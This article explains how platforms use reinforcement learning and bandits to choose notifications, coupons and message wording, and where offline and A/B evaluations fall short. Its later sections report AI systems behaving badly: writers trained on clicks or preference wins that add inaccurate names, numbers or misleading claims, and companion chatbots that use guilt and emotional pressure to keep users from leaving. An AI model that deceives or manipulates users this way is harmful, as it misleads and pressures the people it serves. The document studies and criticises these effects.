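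By 2025 LinkedIn had found conservative Q-learning awkward to run. According to *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, training on the same data could produce policies that behaved very differently, and adding more information about users often made training unstable. The company moved to a decision transformer, the kind of model Douyin uses.

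LinkedIn's version also learns the range of rewards that usually follows each state, so that operators don't request an unrealistic one. They can ask for a reward near the 70th percentile of that range, which is better than usual but well within what the records contain. The system also has more actions to choose from: sending a push notification, showing a badge on the app's icon, or doing nothing.

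In one-week tests on 2% of users, the best version of the transformer produced 0.72% more visits than the conservative policy, with 1.68% fewer notifications and no significant change in click rate. But the transformer could use more than ten times as many features of users and notifications. When the engineers gave a larger conservative network the additional features, they couldn't get a stable policy from it. The new system therefore worked better as a whole, but the tests don't show how the two would compare on equal data.

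### Judging a policy before launch

LinkedIn trained many candidate policies but could test only a few on users, so it needed to estimate from old records how a new policy would perform. The standard method gives more weight to records of actions similar to those the new policy would have taken.

Suppose that the old policy messaged a certain kind of user 20% of the time, at random. In 1,000 records it sent 200 messages, and 60 of those users visited. It waited 800 times, and 160 of those users visited. That makes 220 visits in all. A proposed policy would message the same kind of user 50% of the time. The *propensity* of a recorded action is the probability with which the old policy took it, here 0.2 for sending and 0.8 for waiting. The *importance weight* is the new policy's probability divided by the propensity:

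Weight of a record with a message: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

Weight of a record without one: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

Estimated visits: (60 × 2.5) + (160 × 0.625) = 250

The new policy should therefore lead to about 250 visits per 1,000 decisions, and the company can estimate this without sending any extra messages. Lyft also used weights of this kind to evaluate its coupon policies. The method works only if the company recorded the probabilities correctly and the old policy had some chance of taking each action the new one might take. For example, if the old policy never messaged these users, the company has no records of messages to weight.

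The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so they can become very large. In the earlier example, the system followed the old policy 95% of the time. If a new policy never chooses at random, each decision where it departs from the old one gets a weight of 1 / 0.05, or 20. A user history with three such departures has a weight of over 8,000. The whole estimate may then depend on a few users.

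Prabhakar and colleagues avoided this by weighting only the current decision. This estimate is steadier, but it leaves out how the new policy would change users' later states, for instance by sending them fewer messages that week. Accounting for those later changes is the reason for using reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues compromised by also adjusting for how often each kind of state would arise under the new policy. To make this manageable, they dropped facts that messages can't affect and sorted the rest into bins. In their simulation, this estimate was less biased than the one-decision version and less erratic than one made by multiplying the weights.

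Prabhakar and colleagues compared the one-decision estimates with live results for six policies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line match, the estimates scored 0.94 for notifications sent, 0.90 for visits, 0.82 for click rate and 0.68 for weekly active users. Six policies is a small sample, but the estimates seem to have been good enough to rank candidates. The match was weakest for weekly active users, the measure that best reflects longer-term use.

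The estimates were also too high throughout. Most of the penalised policies appeared to improve the main measures by more than 10%, whereas the one that LinkedIn launched raised visits by 0.24%. The two percentages may have different bases, since the live figure counts every visit to the site. Even so, a manager who relied on the estimates would have expected far too large an improvement.

A narrow estimate can be worse than a wide one if it misses the true value. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, compared methods on about 10,000 public records of clothing recommendations from the Japanese retailer ZOZOTOWN, where they knew the new policy's true click rate was 0.420%. A method that relied on a predictive model, without weights, gave a range of 0.438% to 0.474%, which was too high. The weighted methods gave ranges roughly 20 times as wide, but these included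 the true rate.

A policy learned from past records must eventually be tested on users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how Horizon, Facebook's reinforcement learning platform, did this for notifications. Facebook used estimates from old records to choose which policies to test live. Each chosen policy went to a fraction of users and continued to make some choices at random, and Horizon retrained it daily on the records it generated. The new policy typically performed about as well as the old system at first, then improved as new records accumulated. These users were therefore still part of an experiment, though the company had reason to think the starting policy was tolerable.

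### What a live test can miss

An A/B test removes most of the uncertainty about cause, but only for the outcomes it measures and the time it runs. LinkedIn's 2025 tests each lasted a week, as did the test by Yuan and colleagues, who acknowledge that they don't know the longer-term effects and that measuring them would be costly. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) explains that companies usually stop tests after days or weeks because a long test ties up users and delays the next version of the product.

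People's responses also change over time. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes users who react strongly to a new feature and then lose interest, and others who take time to get used to one. *Focus on the Long-Term* describes a slower kind of learning that Google found with search adverts. People became more or less inclined to click on adverts in general, depending on the quality of those they had already seen. If notifications work the same way, a week of poor ones may do little visible harm while teaching people to ignore later ones. Neither paper studied reinforcement learning, but a test of a learned policy can miss the same kinds of change.

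One remedy is to predict the long-term result from short-term measures, as both *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* and the Google study propose. This works only if the short-term measures still predict the long-term result after the change. Lee and colleagues found that they may not have done so at Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services. The company used a bandit to choose among five push messages and rewarded it for a same-day response. Users who responded the same day were more likely to become customers, but messages with more same-day responses tended to have fewer conversions over 30 days. With only five messages, this could be chance. Thumbtack later tested a policy with a better-chosen reward and found no overall business gain, which the researchers attributed to the messages being too similar.

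Short tests can also include too many frequent users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) describes a site with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include about 150 people, and two-thirds of them would be daily visitors. Doubling the length of a test only halves the distortion. A notification test can avoid the problem if the company counts everyone it assigned to the test, including those who never opened the app.

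Running a test for longer doesn't reveal harms that no one measures. LinkedIn's 2025 results cover visits, notifications sent and click rate. Liang and colleagues judged Kuaishou's new system by daily users, click rate and time spent in the app. None of these measures would show that someone slept badly or resented the interruptions if they kept opening the app. LinkedIn counts a new visit after 30 minutes without activity, so six brief checks spread across a day count as six visits, while an unbroken hour of use counts as one. Yuan and colleagues did report a drop in unfollows, which are at least a form of complaint, but they attribute most of the drop to sending fewer messages.

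*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a perfect A/B test generally can't reveal how many people a change has harmed, because nobody experiences both versions. Suppose 80% of users are still active after three months under the old policy, and 80% under the new one. The data would be the same whether the new policy affected no one or drove away 20% of all users, who would otherwise have stayed, and kept another 20%, who would otherwise have left.

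Knowing more about the users narrows the range. Suppose half of them are light users, and the share of these who stay active falls from 70% to 62% under the new policy. The other half are heavy users, and their share rises from 90% to 98%. The overall average is still 80%, but the new policy must have driven away at least 8% of the light users, or 4% of everyone. Kallus's formulas give a range of 4% to 20% for the true share of all users driven away, and a larger test would not narrow it. These results apply to any A/B test, whatever the type of policy.

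LinkedIn has looked for such patterns in its own experiments. In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) analysed thousands of tests of product changes. They used an index that is 0 when everyone has the same level of engagement and rises as engagement becomes more unequal. Changes with no effect on average often affected some users, frequently in ways their designers had not intended. In one case, promoting a feature did no harm on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn cancelled it.

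Notifications strongly affected the index. Sending new members one or two in their first week raised average engagement and reduced inequality, because it mainly brought back people who were about to drop out. The index improves when people return, even if they were happier away from the site, so it can show that a policy treats groups differently but not whether either group is better off.

To measure slow effects, a company needs a *holdout group*, a random set of users from whom it withholds changes for a long time. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep one to measure the combined effect of many experiments, since each experiment measures only a single change. LinkedIn's published tests also measure one change at a time. The company gave the conservative policy to all its users and later used it as the baseline for the decision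 transformer. If years of notifications chosen by learned policies had gradually made people more distracted or less responsive, both groups in the 2025 test would already have been affected, and comparing them would not have shown it.

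## Choosing discounts and offers over time

The slow effects that short tests miss matter even more for discounts, because a discount can change what a customer expects to pay. A discount also costs the company money each time a customer uses it, while an ordinary reminder costs almost nothing to send.

Much of that money goes to orders that would have happened anyway. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of ordering this week, and the company would make $15 on the order. If the company sends nothing, its expected profit is $1.50 (10% of $15). A $10 coupon raises the chance of an order to 14% but reduces the profit on it to $5. The company can then expect 40% more orders, but its expected profit falls by more than half, to $0.70 (14% of $5). To break even, the coupon would have to raise the chance of an order to 30%.

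A long-run policy also accounts for the offer's effect on later orders. The coupon in the example loses 80 cents this week. It is a good investment if it turns the customer into a regular who is worth several dollars more, but it loses more than 80 cents overall if she starts waiting for coupons.

### How one discount affects the next

Liu's *Dynamic Coupon Targeting Using Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes three such effects from earlier research on pricing. One involves the *reference price*, the price a customer has come to see as normal. Someone who got 50% off last week may see 20% off as a bad deal this week, so the company has to offer more to get the same response. If this effect outweighs the others, the company should start with small discounts and raise them slowly.

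If people who buy once become more likely to buy again, out of habit or loyalty, a large early discount brings in customers who will later pay closer to full price. The company should then start with large discounts and reduce them over time.

Variety-seeking customers tire of a product after buying it and want something different next time. Giving them a large discount increases sales now but reduces later ones, so the advice is to keep discounts small and steady.

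A large discount helps a new customer form a habit of buying, but it also lowers their reference price (the price they expect to pay), which is a reason to keep the discount small. Which effect is stronger depends on the product, and a company can find out only from data.

### Coupons on Taobao Live

Liu studied the question on Taobao Live, a Chinese livestream shopping service where hosts sell clothes, cosmetics and jewellery. Soon after a viewer enters a host's channel, a coupon appears, for example ¥15 off a purchase of ¥99 or more. It expires when the viewer leaves. Liu sorted the coupons into 25 types, using five levels of discount and five levels of minimum spending. The records cover three months of 2019, when 1,020,898 active users received nearly 26 million coupons. The platform was still experimenting and gave out coupons at random, so the records show how similar people responded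 to different offers.

Liu looked for a reference-price effect by comparing people who had happened to get a small discount (16–25%) with people who had got a large one (46–70%). Both groups' next coupon was a medium one (26–45%).

| First coupon | Share who used it | Share who used the medium coupon that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Small discount | 5.21% | 9.82% |
| Large discount | 11.30% | 7.85% |

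The large discount sold more immediately but made the next coupon less attractive. Suppose, for example, that every purchase is a ¥100 item and the small, medium and large discounts are 20%, 35% and 58%. The large coupon brings in ¥4.75 per person immediately and the small one ¥4.17, so a policy that maximizes only immediate revenue would choose the large one. Over both coupons, though, starting with the large one brings in ¥9.85 per person and starting with the small one ¥10.55.

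Liu found no sign of habit or variety-seeking. Among people who got two large discounts in a row, about 11% bought something with the second, whether or not they had bought with the first. Liu attributes this to shoppers having little loyalty when they buy clothes and cosmetics.

Liu used *batch-constrained Q-learning*, which excludes actions that are rare in the records, while LinkedIn's conservative method only lowers their value. Liu excluded any coupon whose estimated probability in a given situation was less than 5% of the most common coupon's. The state held more than 300 facts about the customer, host, product and video, including the average, smallest and largest discounts the customer had received. The reward was revenue after the discount, and the discount factor for future rewards was 0.99 per coupon.

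Liu tested the policy on the same million people for two weeks in January 2020. About 102,000 of them got coupons chosen by the learned policy. Another 102,000 got coupons chosen by a *structural model*, which also plans ahead but relies on explicit equations for how people search, buy and leave. The rest continued to get random coupons. Compared with random coupons, revenue per person was 60% higher under the learned policy and 39% higher under the structural model.

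In the published abstract of *Dynamic Coupon Targeting Using Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu reports that the method raised revenue by twice as much as static policies, which optimise each coupon separately, and by 20% more than the structural model. The comparison with static policies comes from the old records, where the estimated gain over random coupons was 62% for the learned policy and 28% for the best static ones. The field test included no static policy. The 20% appears to be the difference in percentage points between the learned policy's gain and the structural model's. In the field test, the learned policy brought in 15% more revenue than the structural model.

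Random coupons are also easy to beat, since some took more than 70% off. The two-week test was short for a policy meant to plan ahead. Users got a coupon every 3.6 days on average, so each got about four during the test, while Liu had trained the policy to plan over 25 coupons.

### What the policy learned

The learned policy gave new customers more small discounts than a static policy did, and it raised the discounts as customers received more coupons. Starting small and increasing discounts later makes sense when customers judge prices against a reference price. When Liu gave later revenue the same weight as immediate revenue, the policy started with smaller discounts and raised them more steeply.

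Discounts rose faster for people who spent little. In the random records, a large discount brought in ¥3.80 per coupon from the lowest-spending tenth of users, and a small one brought in ¥1.70. For the highest-spending tenth, a large discount brought in ¥31.10 and a small one ¥36.40. The highest spenders may have needed some discount to prompt a purchase, but its size mattered little to them.

The policy also offered less when the host had a higher attractiveness score, which the platform calculates from hosts' profile pictures and voices. Liu suggests that viewers enjoy these channels more and so need a smaller financial reward. The same viewer could therefore get different discounts depending on the host.

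Rising discounts give customers a reason to wait. Liu found no strategic waiting in the records, but the coupons were random then, so customers had no pattern to notice. Two weeks may also have been too short for them to notice the new pattern. Discounts can't rise forever, and only 1.18% of users reached the highest level at least twice in a row during the three months of records. That is too few to show how people behave once their coupons stop improving.

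Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Targeting*, found a different pattern with simulated customers. Several price promotions in a row at the start could catch the attention of price-sensitive people, and gaps between later promotions gave customers time to adjust their reference prices. The best sequence varied widely with how engaged a customer was. The learned policy earned 26.75% more long-term revenue on average than methods without deep reinforcement learning, but giving future revenue too much weight reduced the total. These results depend on how well the simulator imitates real customers.

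### Resetting what customers expect

A large American home-decor retailer ran a related experiment without reinforcement learning. It emailed each customer a daily coupon for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off. The system described in *Personalized Promotions in Practice* estimated q(v), the chance that the customer would buy that day if the discount were v, and sent the coupon with the highest value of

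(1 − λv) × q(v)

When λ is 1, this is the chance of a sale multiplied by the share of the full price that the customer pays, so the policy maximises that day's expected revenue. If the coupons would cost more than the day's budget, an employee raises λ so that the system chooses large discounts less often.

Suppose one customer has a 2% chance of buying with a 12% coupon and a 2.1% chance with a 20% coupon. With λ at 1, the scores are 1.76 and 1.68, so she gets the 12% coupon. Another customer's chance rises from 0.5% with the smaller coupon to 1% with the larger one. His scores are 0.44 and 0.80, so he gets the 20% coupon.

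This policy is myopic, but its offers still vary from day to day, so varied offers don't prove that a system plans ahead. The largest coupon of the past week is one of the 61 facts in the model. After a good coupon, the customer's estimated sensitivity to discounts falls, and the system tends to send a smaller one next.

The retailer assigned 20 million customers at random to the new system or the old one, with the same discount budget for both. Over 11 days of the test, the new system's revenue was 4.5% higher and its profit 5.6% higher. These gains are smaller than the 60% at Taobao Live, but they were measured against a working system instead of random coupons. The retailer sent 12% more of the coupons for 12% off, and revenue from them tripled. The researchers concluded that the system was sending these small discounts to people who would have bought anyway.

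To study reference prices directly, the retailer gave another 150,000 customers random coupons of 12% to 20% for 11 days. Customers were generally less likely to buy when their best recent coupon had been large. The size of the best recent coupon also predicted purchases better than the average size did, so a single generous offer may affect expectations more than several moderate ones.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Among people offered a small coupon (12% or 15%), those who had received only small ones in the previous three days bought 7% more often than those who had received a large one. With a seven-day window, the difference was 137%. But fewer than one customer in a thousand bought anything on a given day, and only one in 128 would get seven small coupons in a row by chance, so the 137% may be based on very few purchases. Xia, Narayanamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in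 *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions*, also identified the rarity of purchases as the main difficulty in learning whom to send coupons. In their simulations, the bandit and deep reinforcement learning methods that were not prone to mistaking chance purchases for patterns beat fixed policies.

The retail researchers then worked out the best long-run sequence of offers for a simplified customer who remembers only the best offer from the past few days. Suppose her memory lasts three days and the retailer can offer 10% or 20% off. The expected revenue per day, in cents, is as follows.

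| Today's offer | Best offer in the past three days was 10% | Best offer in the past three days was 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7 |
| 20% | 20 | 7 |

Offering 10% every day earns 8 cents a day. Offering 20% every day earns 7, and so does alternating between the two, because the customer always remembers a recent 20% offer. Offering 10% for three days and then 20% for one earns 7 cents on each of the first three days and 20 on the fourth, an average of 10.25 cents a day, because the three weaker offers make her forget the last good one.

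The researchers proved that, for such a customer, there is always a best plan with this structure. When the company lowers the discount, it keeps the new level for as long as the customer's memory lasts, and when it raises the discount, it offers the new level only once. With a three-day memory and more levels to choose from, a week might run 15%, 15%, 15%, 12%, 12%, 12%, 20%. In some cases, the best plan is the same discount every day. The proof assumes that the customer never learns the cycle, but someone who knew that 20% came every Sunday could wait for it.

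The retailer never tried such a cycle. At the end of 2024 it moved away from personalised coupons and began offering everyone the biggest discount every day. It had phased the system out by early 2025. In the researchers' model, a customer who gets 20% off every day comes to expect it.

### Sharing out a limited budget

*BCRLSP* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes using reinforcement learning to divide a budget among users of Taobao Special Offer Edition, another Alibaba shopping app. A daily check-in gives each user a cash bonus to spend within 24 hours. The fourth bonus in a cycle of up to seven days is larger than the first three, and then the cycle starts again. The system's reward is 1 if the user logs in the next day and 0 if not, so purchases don't directly affect it. The system plans over a single cycle of four bonuses.

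It first uses batch-constrained Q-learning to estimate the value of each bonus for each user, as if money were no object. It then chooses the bonus with the highest value of

Q − λc

where c is the cost of the bonus and λ is a number that keeps average spending within the limit. Suppose that a ¥1 bonus would lead to 2.0 further logins by one user and a ¥2 bonus to 2.2. For another user, the figures are 1.0 and 1.6. With λ at 0.4, the first user scores 1.6 for the small bonus and 1.4 for the large one, and gets the small one. The second scores 0.6 and 0.8, and gets the large one. The extra yuan goes to the person whose behaviour it changes more, and the more loyal user gets less.

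In live and offline tests, this method kept more users coming back at a lower cost than the alternatives. The company can change the budget without retraining the policy, because the budget is used only in the second step. The drawback is that the Q-values are calculated as if later bonuses had no spending limit, although the same budget will restrict those too.

At Lyft, Ramachandiran and colleagues included the budget in the long-run calculation. They sorted riders into eight groups, which they call stages, by whether the recency, frequency and value of each rider's trips in the past 28 days were above or below the median. "Champions" were high on all three measures and "dormant" riders were low on all of them. "New" riders had ridden recently but not often, and had spent little. Each week, the policy either offered a rider a coupon or did not.

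The researchers used 52 weeks of records to estimate the average reward that week for riders in each stage and their chance of moving to each other stage, with and without a coupon. They used propensity weighting to correct for how Lyft had handed out coupons. This corrects only for differences between riders that appear in the records.

They then used a *linear programme*, a method for maximising a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. It calculates how many weeks riders should spend in each stage with and without a coupon, giving later weeks less weight. The results must be consistent with how riders move between stages and keep the total number of coupons under the cap. The policy is the share of weeks in each stage that come with a coupon. If half do, a rider in that stage has a 50% chance of getting one.

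The calculation also gives each limit a *shadow price*, the long-term value the company would gain if it relaxed that limit by one unit. Suppose a company has 100 coupons. A coupon adds $6 of long-term value for each of 50 new riders, $4 for each of 100 lapsed riders and $1 for each of 200 regular riders. The best plan is to give one to every new rider and to half the lapsed ones. A 101st coupon would go to another lapsed rider and add $4, so $4 is the shadow price of the budget. If a coupon costs $2, the company should pay for more. Once it has 150, the next one would go to a regular rider and add only $1, so it should stop.

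A rule that protects one group also has a shadow price. If the company with 100 coupons must give at least 20 to regular riders, those 20 would otherwise go to lapsed riders. Each one adds $1 instead of $4, so the rule's shadow price is $3 per coupon. The real calculation is harder because a coupon this week changes a rider's stage next week, which changes the value of later coupons.

In the Lyft records, a coupon nearly tripled the immediate reward from "hibernating" riders, who had spent a lot but had not ridden recently or often. It did little for champions. A coupon also more than doubled the chance that a "promising" rider, who had spent a lot and ridden recently but not often, would become a champion. Lyft had previously given relatively more coupons to champions and other regulars. The new policy moved some of these to lapsed high spenders and to recent but infrequent riders.

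With the same number of coupons, the offline estimate of customer lifetime value was 19% higher than under past practice. The gain over a myopic policy was 8%, which implies that the myopic policy would have been about 10% better than past practice. Roughly half of the 19% gain therefore came from choosing recipients better, without planning ahead.

The stages leave out the coupons a rider has already had, so the model treats a new rider who has just received three coupons the same as one who has received none. It captures that coupons tend to move people into more active stages, but not when a particular rider has come to expect them. Liu's state included past discounts, and the policy learned to start with small ones. Ramachandiran and colleagues' policy shifts coupons towards new riders, and its estimated benefit could shrink if those riders begin to treat the discounted fare as normal.

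Their method can handle six kinds of limits: total spending, spending within each group of customers, how often the company uses each kind of offer, offers that compete for one budget, who is eligible, and the minimum coverage of each group. They describe the frequency limit as protection against fatigue, but it applies to the average across all riders, so one person could still get a coupon every week. The minimum-coverage rule, which they call a fairness guardrail, keeps the company from neglecting any group, but it does not require that people pay similar prices.

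None of these limits measures whether an offer leaves a customer better off. A coupon that saves a rider money on a necessary trip counts the same as one that prompts a trip she later regrets, if both bring in the same reward. The shadow price of a protective limit measures how much long-term value the company gives up by keeping the limit, but not what riders gain from it.

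## Choosing and writing the message

A company can announce the same discount in many ways, and trying another wording costs almost nothing. Companies often use a bandit algorithm to find wording that works, because the results of a message usually arrive within hours.

### Why Duolingo rests its best reminders

Duolingo, a language-learning app, sends its users daily reminders to practise. Its staff write the reminders in advance, and the app used to pick one at random. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020), by Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, describes the algorithm that replaced random selection. According to a Duolingo blog post, the engineers began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. A reminder counted as successful if the learner then completed a lesson. In the data that Duolingo released, the learner had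 to do so within two hours.

Duolingo scores each reminder against others sent to the same type of learner, because some reminders go only to certain people and raw success rates would be misleading. One kind makes sense only for learners who have bet that they will keep up their daily streak, and many of them would practise anyway. For example, 30% of these learners might practise after the reminder about the bet and 29% after other reminders. Among learners in general, 11% might practise after some other reminder and 10% after the rest. The reminder about the bet has the higher success rate, but in relative terms it improves on the alternatives by only about 3%, while the other one improves on them by 10%.

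A standard bandit finds the best option and keeps using it. Duolingo's records showed that reminders worked best on people who had never seen them and lost force with repetition, so its bandit subtracts a penalty that fades as the reminder rests:

score today = s − c × 0.5^(d/h)

Here s is the reminder's score when fresh, c is the full penalty, d is the number of days since the learner last saw it, and h is the number of days it takes the penalty to halve. Duolingo based this decay on the forgetting curve it uses to measure how well people remember words. Suppose a reminder scores 10 when fresh, and the penalty starts at 8 and halves every 10 days. The score is about 2.5 the day after the learner sees the reminder, 6 after 10 days and 8 after 20. An unseen reminder with a score of 7 would be the better choice for the first two weeks.

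The score accounts for how past reminders affect today's response, but not for how today's reminder will affect tomorrow's. So the bandit may use its best reminder on a day when an ordinary one would have worked just as well. Even so, Yancey and Settles reported a 0.5% rise in daily active users and a 2% rise in the share of new users who kept coming back. The best wording also varied by course. A reminder that just said it was time for the language did very well with people learning Chinese but was usually not the best for people learning English.

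### Thompson sampling with two messages

Duolingo had 200 million results to learn from, but a company with a new message has almost none. Suppose 3 of 10 recipients opened message A and 1 of 5 opened message B. If the company now sends only A, it will never find out whether B did worse only by chance.

*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, deals with this by choosing at random in proportion to what the evidence leaves open. If every open rate p was equally likely to begin with, the plausibility of each rate after these results is proportional to

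A: p³(1 − p)⁷

B: p(1 − p)⁴

A's curve peaks at 30% and B's at 20%, but B's is wider because fewer people have received B. For each new recipient, the program draws one open rate at random from each curve and sends the message with the higher draw. If it draws 28% for A and 35% for B, it sends B. With these two curves, it sends B about 39% of the time. The program then records the recipient's response and updates the curve for the message it sent.

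As results accumulate, the curves narrow and the algorithm experiments less. If A reaches 30 opens from 100 messages and B reaches 10 from 50, the open rates are the same as before, but B now has the higher draw only about 10% of the time.

### Eleven months of assembled messages

In *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026) tested a system that uses Thompson sampling and is sold by Aampe, where all three work. The trial covered 8.8 million lapsed users of a large delivery app. A random 90% received messages from the system, and the other 10% continued to get the app's usual messages.

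Marketers supply the system with message parts, such as greetings, selling points and types of offer. The system assembles them into a message for each person and chooses the time and channel. Its reward combines app visits, signs of interest and purchases. For the first four months, marketers kept adding and revising parts. For the next seven, they made no changes to the parts, but the system kept learning. The figures are changes relative to the usual messages.

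| Measure | Four months with marketers | Seven months without |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an open from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Days with any engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| Days with a purchase | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

A company would see an effect about 200 times as large if it judged the system by notification opens rather than purchases. Some of the gap between opens and engagement may arise because the percentages have different bases. If only 4% of active days had begun with a tap on a notification, 65% more taps would add about 2.6 active days per 100, which is nearly the whole rise in engagement. If 10% had begun that way, there would be 6.5 extra taps per 100 active days, and more than half of them would have fallen on days when people were going to use the app anyway. Jeunen and colleagues don't say which share is closer to the actual one. In either case, the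 additional visits led to few purchases, and in the second phase purchases may not have increased at all.

Jeunen and colleagues don't report how many messages each group received, so some of the additional opens may have come from sending more messages. They also don't report opt-outs or user satisfaction. The system controlled timing and channel as well as wording, so the trial can't show how much the wording contributed.

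The gains grew while the marketers were at work, levelled off for about four months after they stopped, and were falling by the end. The researchers infer that humans are still needed to supply fresh material. That is plausible, but the phase without marketers came second for everyone, so recipients may also have been tiring of the system's messages in general.

### Notifications written by language models

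Kuaishou's staff can write only a few thousand notifications a day, while users upload hundreds of millions of videos. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *PushGen* how the company automated the writing. One model turns a video's images, speech and title into a description. A language model then uses the description to write several notifications in set styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. The engineers trained it on more than 70,000 past notifications, after removing those that got few clicks or led to videos people disliked or quickly abandoned.

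A separate *reward model* then predicts how well each candidate text will do and picks one. To train it, Kuaishou sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and recorded which text had the higher click rate. Comparing texts for the same video cancels out the effects of the creator's popularity and the subject's appeal. The reward model identified the text with the higher click rate 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 79% when the click rates were far apart and 70% when they were close.

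In the live test, PushGen replaced 85% of the notifications that an earlier, much larger language model had written, and the click rate on the replacements rose by 14%. Daily active users rose by 0.067%. As in the delivery-app trial, the effect on clicks was about 200 times the effect on the broader measure. The published results don't include opt-outs or complaints.

PushGen's writing model is trained to imitate past notifications, and clicks influence only the reward model's choice among finished texts. Bie and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to train the writing model to score higher with the reward model, but decided against it. Notifications that mention a pop idol or a specific number often get many more clicks, so a model trained to maximise predicted clicks can learn to add names and numbers whether or not they appear in the video. Choosing among finished texts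 has the same bias, but the options are limited to what a model trained to imitate past notifications has produced.

Another approach is to give the language model successful messages as examples. *CRMAgent* (Quan, Li and Chen, 2025) does this for online merchants whose messages get a poor response. The system scores past messages by what customers did in the following week, with one point for reading, four for clicking on a product and minus five for unsubscribing. A language model compares the highest-scoring quarter of messages with the lowest, writes down what seems to explain the difference and uses this to rewrite the weak messages.

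The rewrites tend to add urgency and state the incentive explicitly. A cheerful note about best-sellers became a "Limited Time Offer!" that urged customers to buy before the goods were gone. A reminder about a forgotten shopping basket became an offer of 3 ringgit off any order of 15 ringgit or more. The system receives details of the merchant's vouchers, so the discount may well have been real, but Quan and colleagues don't describe any step that checks whether a deadline or shortage exists.

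They did not test the rewrites on customers either. The language model that wrote the new versions also judged them, and it chose them over the originals in 78% of 3,957 comparisons. When a different company's model judged them, the figure fell to 55%. The writing model was told to produce persuasive, "action-driven" text and the judge was told to pick the more persuasive message, so the result mostly shows that the writing model followed its instructions.

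### Training the writer on clicks

Meta did train a writer on clicks, for adverts rather than notifications. On Facebook, advertisers type in a text and a language model suggests variations, which they can use, edit or ignore. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a reward model on pairs of past adverts that were identical except for the text. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the writer so as to maximise

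predicted appeal − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the writing model has moved from its starting version. Penalising drift discourages strange text that the reward model scores too highly. The engineers added the length penalty because the adverts tended to be too long. Each text receives its whole reward at once, so this is myopic reinforcement learning, which optimises only immediate reward.

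In early 2024, Meta randomly gave nearly 35,000 advertisers either a text-writing model trained with reinforcement learning to get clicks or one trained to imitate good examples. Over ten weeks, the click rate was about 3.3% with the first model and 3.1% with the second, a relative increase of 6.7%. Advertisers with the first model also used more variations of their adverts. Jiang and colleagues chose clicks as the reward because purchases are too rare to learn from easily. Their main results don't cover purchases or how the adverts affected the people who saw them.

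Click records contain a lot of noise, and a model trained on them can learn the noise too. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba collected 50,000 cases in which a machine-written product title had beaten a human one. A model trained on these cases beat human titles only 42% of the time. Many of the products had few views, so many of the wins were due to chance. The team then halved the weight of any win that did not recur in a second group of users under identical conditions, and gave more weight to large wins. They also had the model copy a wider range of styles. The improved model raised clicks by 1.11% over human titles and advertising revenue per thousand views by 1.02%.

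Kuaishou's newer system also learns from clicks. *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on daily click records to choose a video for each user and then write a notification for it. The live system uses only the choice of video, so we can learn little about wording from its results. In a two-week test on about 150 million users, clicks rose by only 0.43%, but the share of viewers who said they disliked the video fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. Better matching can evidently reduce complaints while adding few clicks, so a company that measured only clicks would have missed most of the benefit.

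### The wording that clicks favour

Clicks measure whether a message got people's attention. When the reward is based on clicks alone, a false deadline that draws as many clicks as a real one earns the same reward, because nothing in the reward depends on whether the message is true.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this kind of selection makes text less truthful. Two language models wrote pairs of sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. Another language model played twenty customers, who read each pair and said which pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models that wrote the pitches on the winning ones. This method is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it also pushes models toward text that customers prefer. Finally, a further model checked pitches for new products against the product descriptions.

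With the basic version of the training, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for one writer and from 2.28% to 2.41% for the other, even though both writers had instructions to be truthful. On 1,024 products, that is about 5 more misleading pitches from the first writer and 1 more from the second. The second writer became considerably more persuasive, while the first hardly improved despite its larger rise in misleading pitches. This is some evidence that exaggeration was not what won customers over. Human participants preferred the pitches the second writer produced after a fuller version of the training in 56% of 925 comparisons, so it had learned something that also works on people.

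After training, Kuaishou's reward model chose a range of styles. It picked suspense for 12% of videos, emotion for 11%, practical advice for 9% and a plot summary for 14%, and kept the old text for 17%. The share for suspense had doubled, and the share for practical advice had grown fivefold. The clearest warning comes from the experiment that Bie and colleagues abandoned, in which names and numbers raised clicks whether or not they were accurate. So far, there is good evidence that selecting messages by clicks can reward inaccuracy, but little evidence of how often it does so in messages that companies actually send.

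### When the user says goodbye

Wording can also get people to stay when they are trying to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. These chatbots reply within a conversation instead of sending notifications, but their makers also profit when people stay longer.

The researchers had a language model pose as a user, chat briefly with the bot and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

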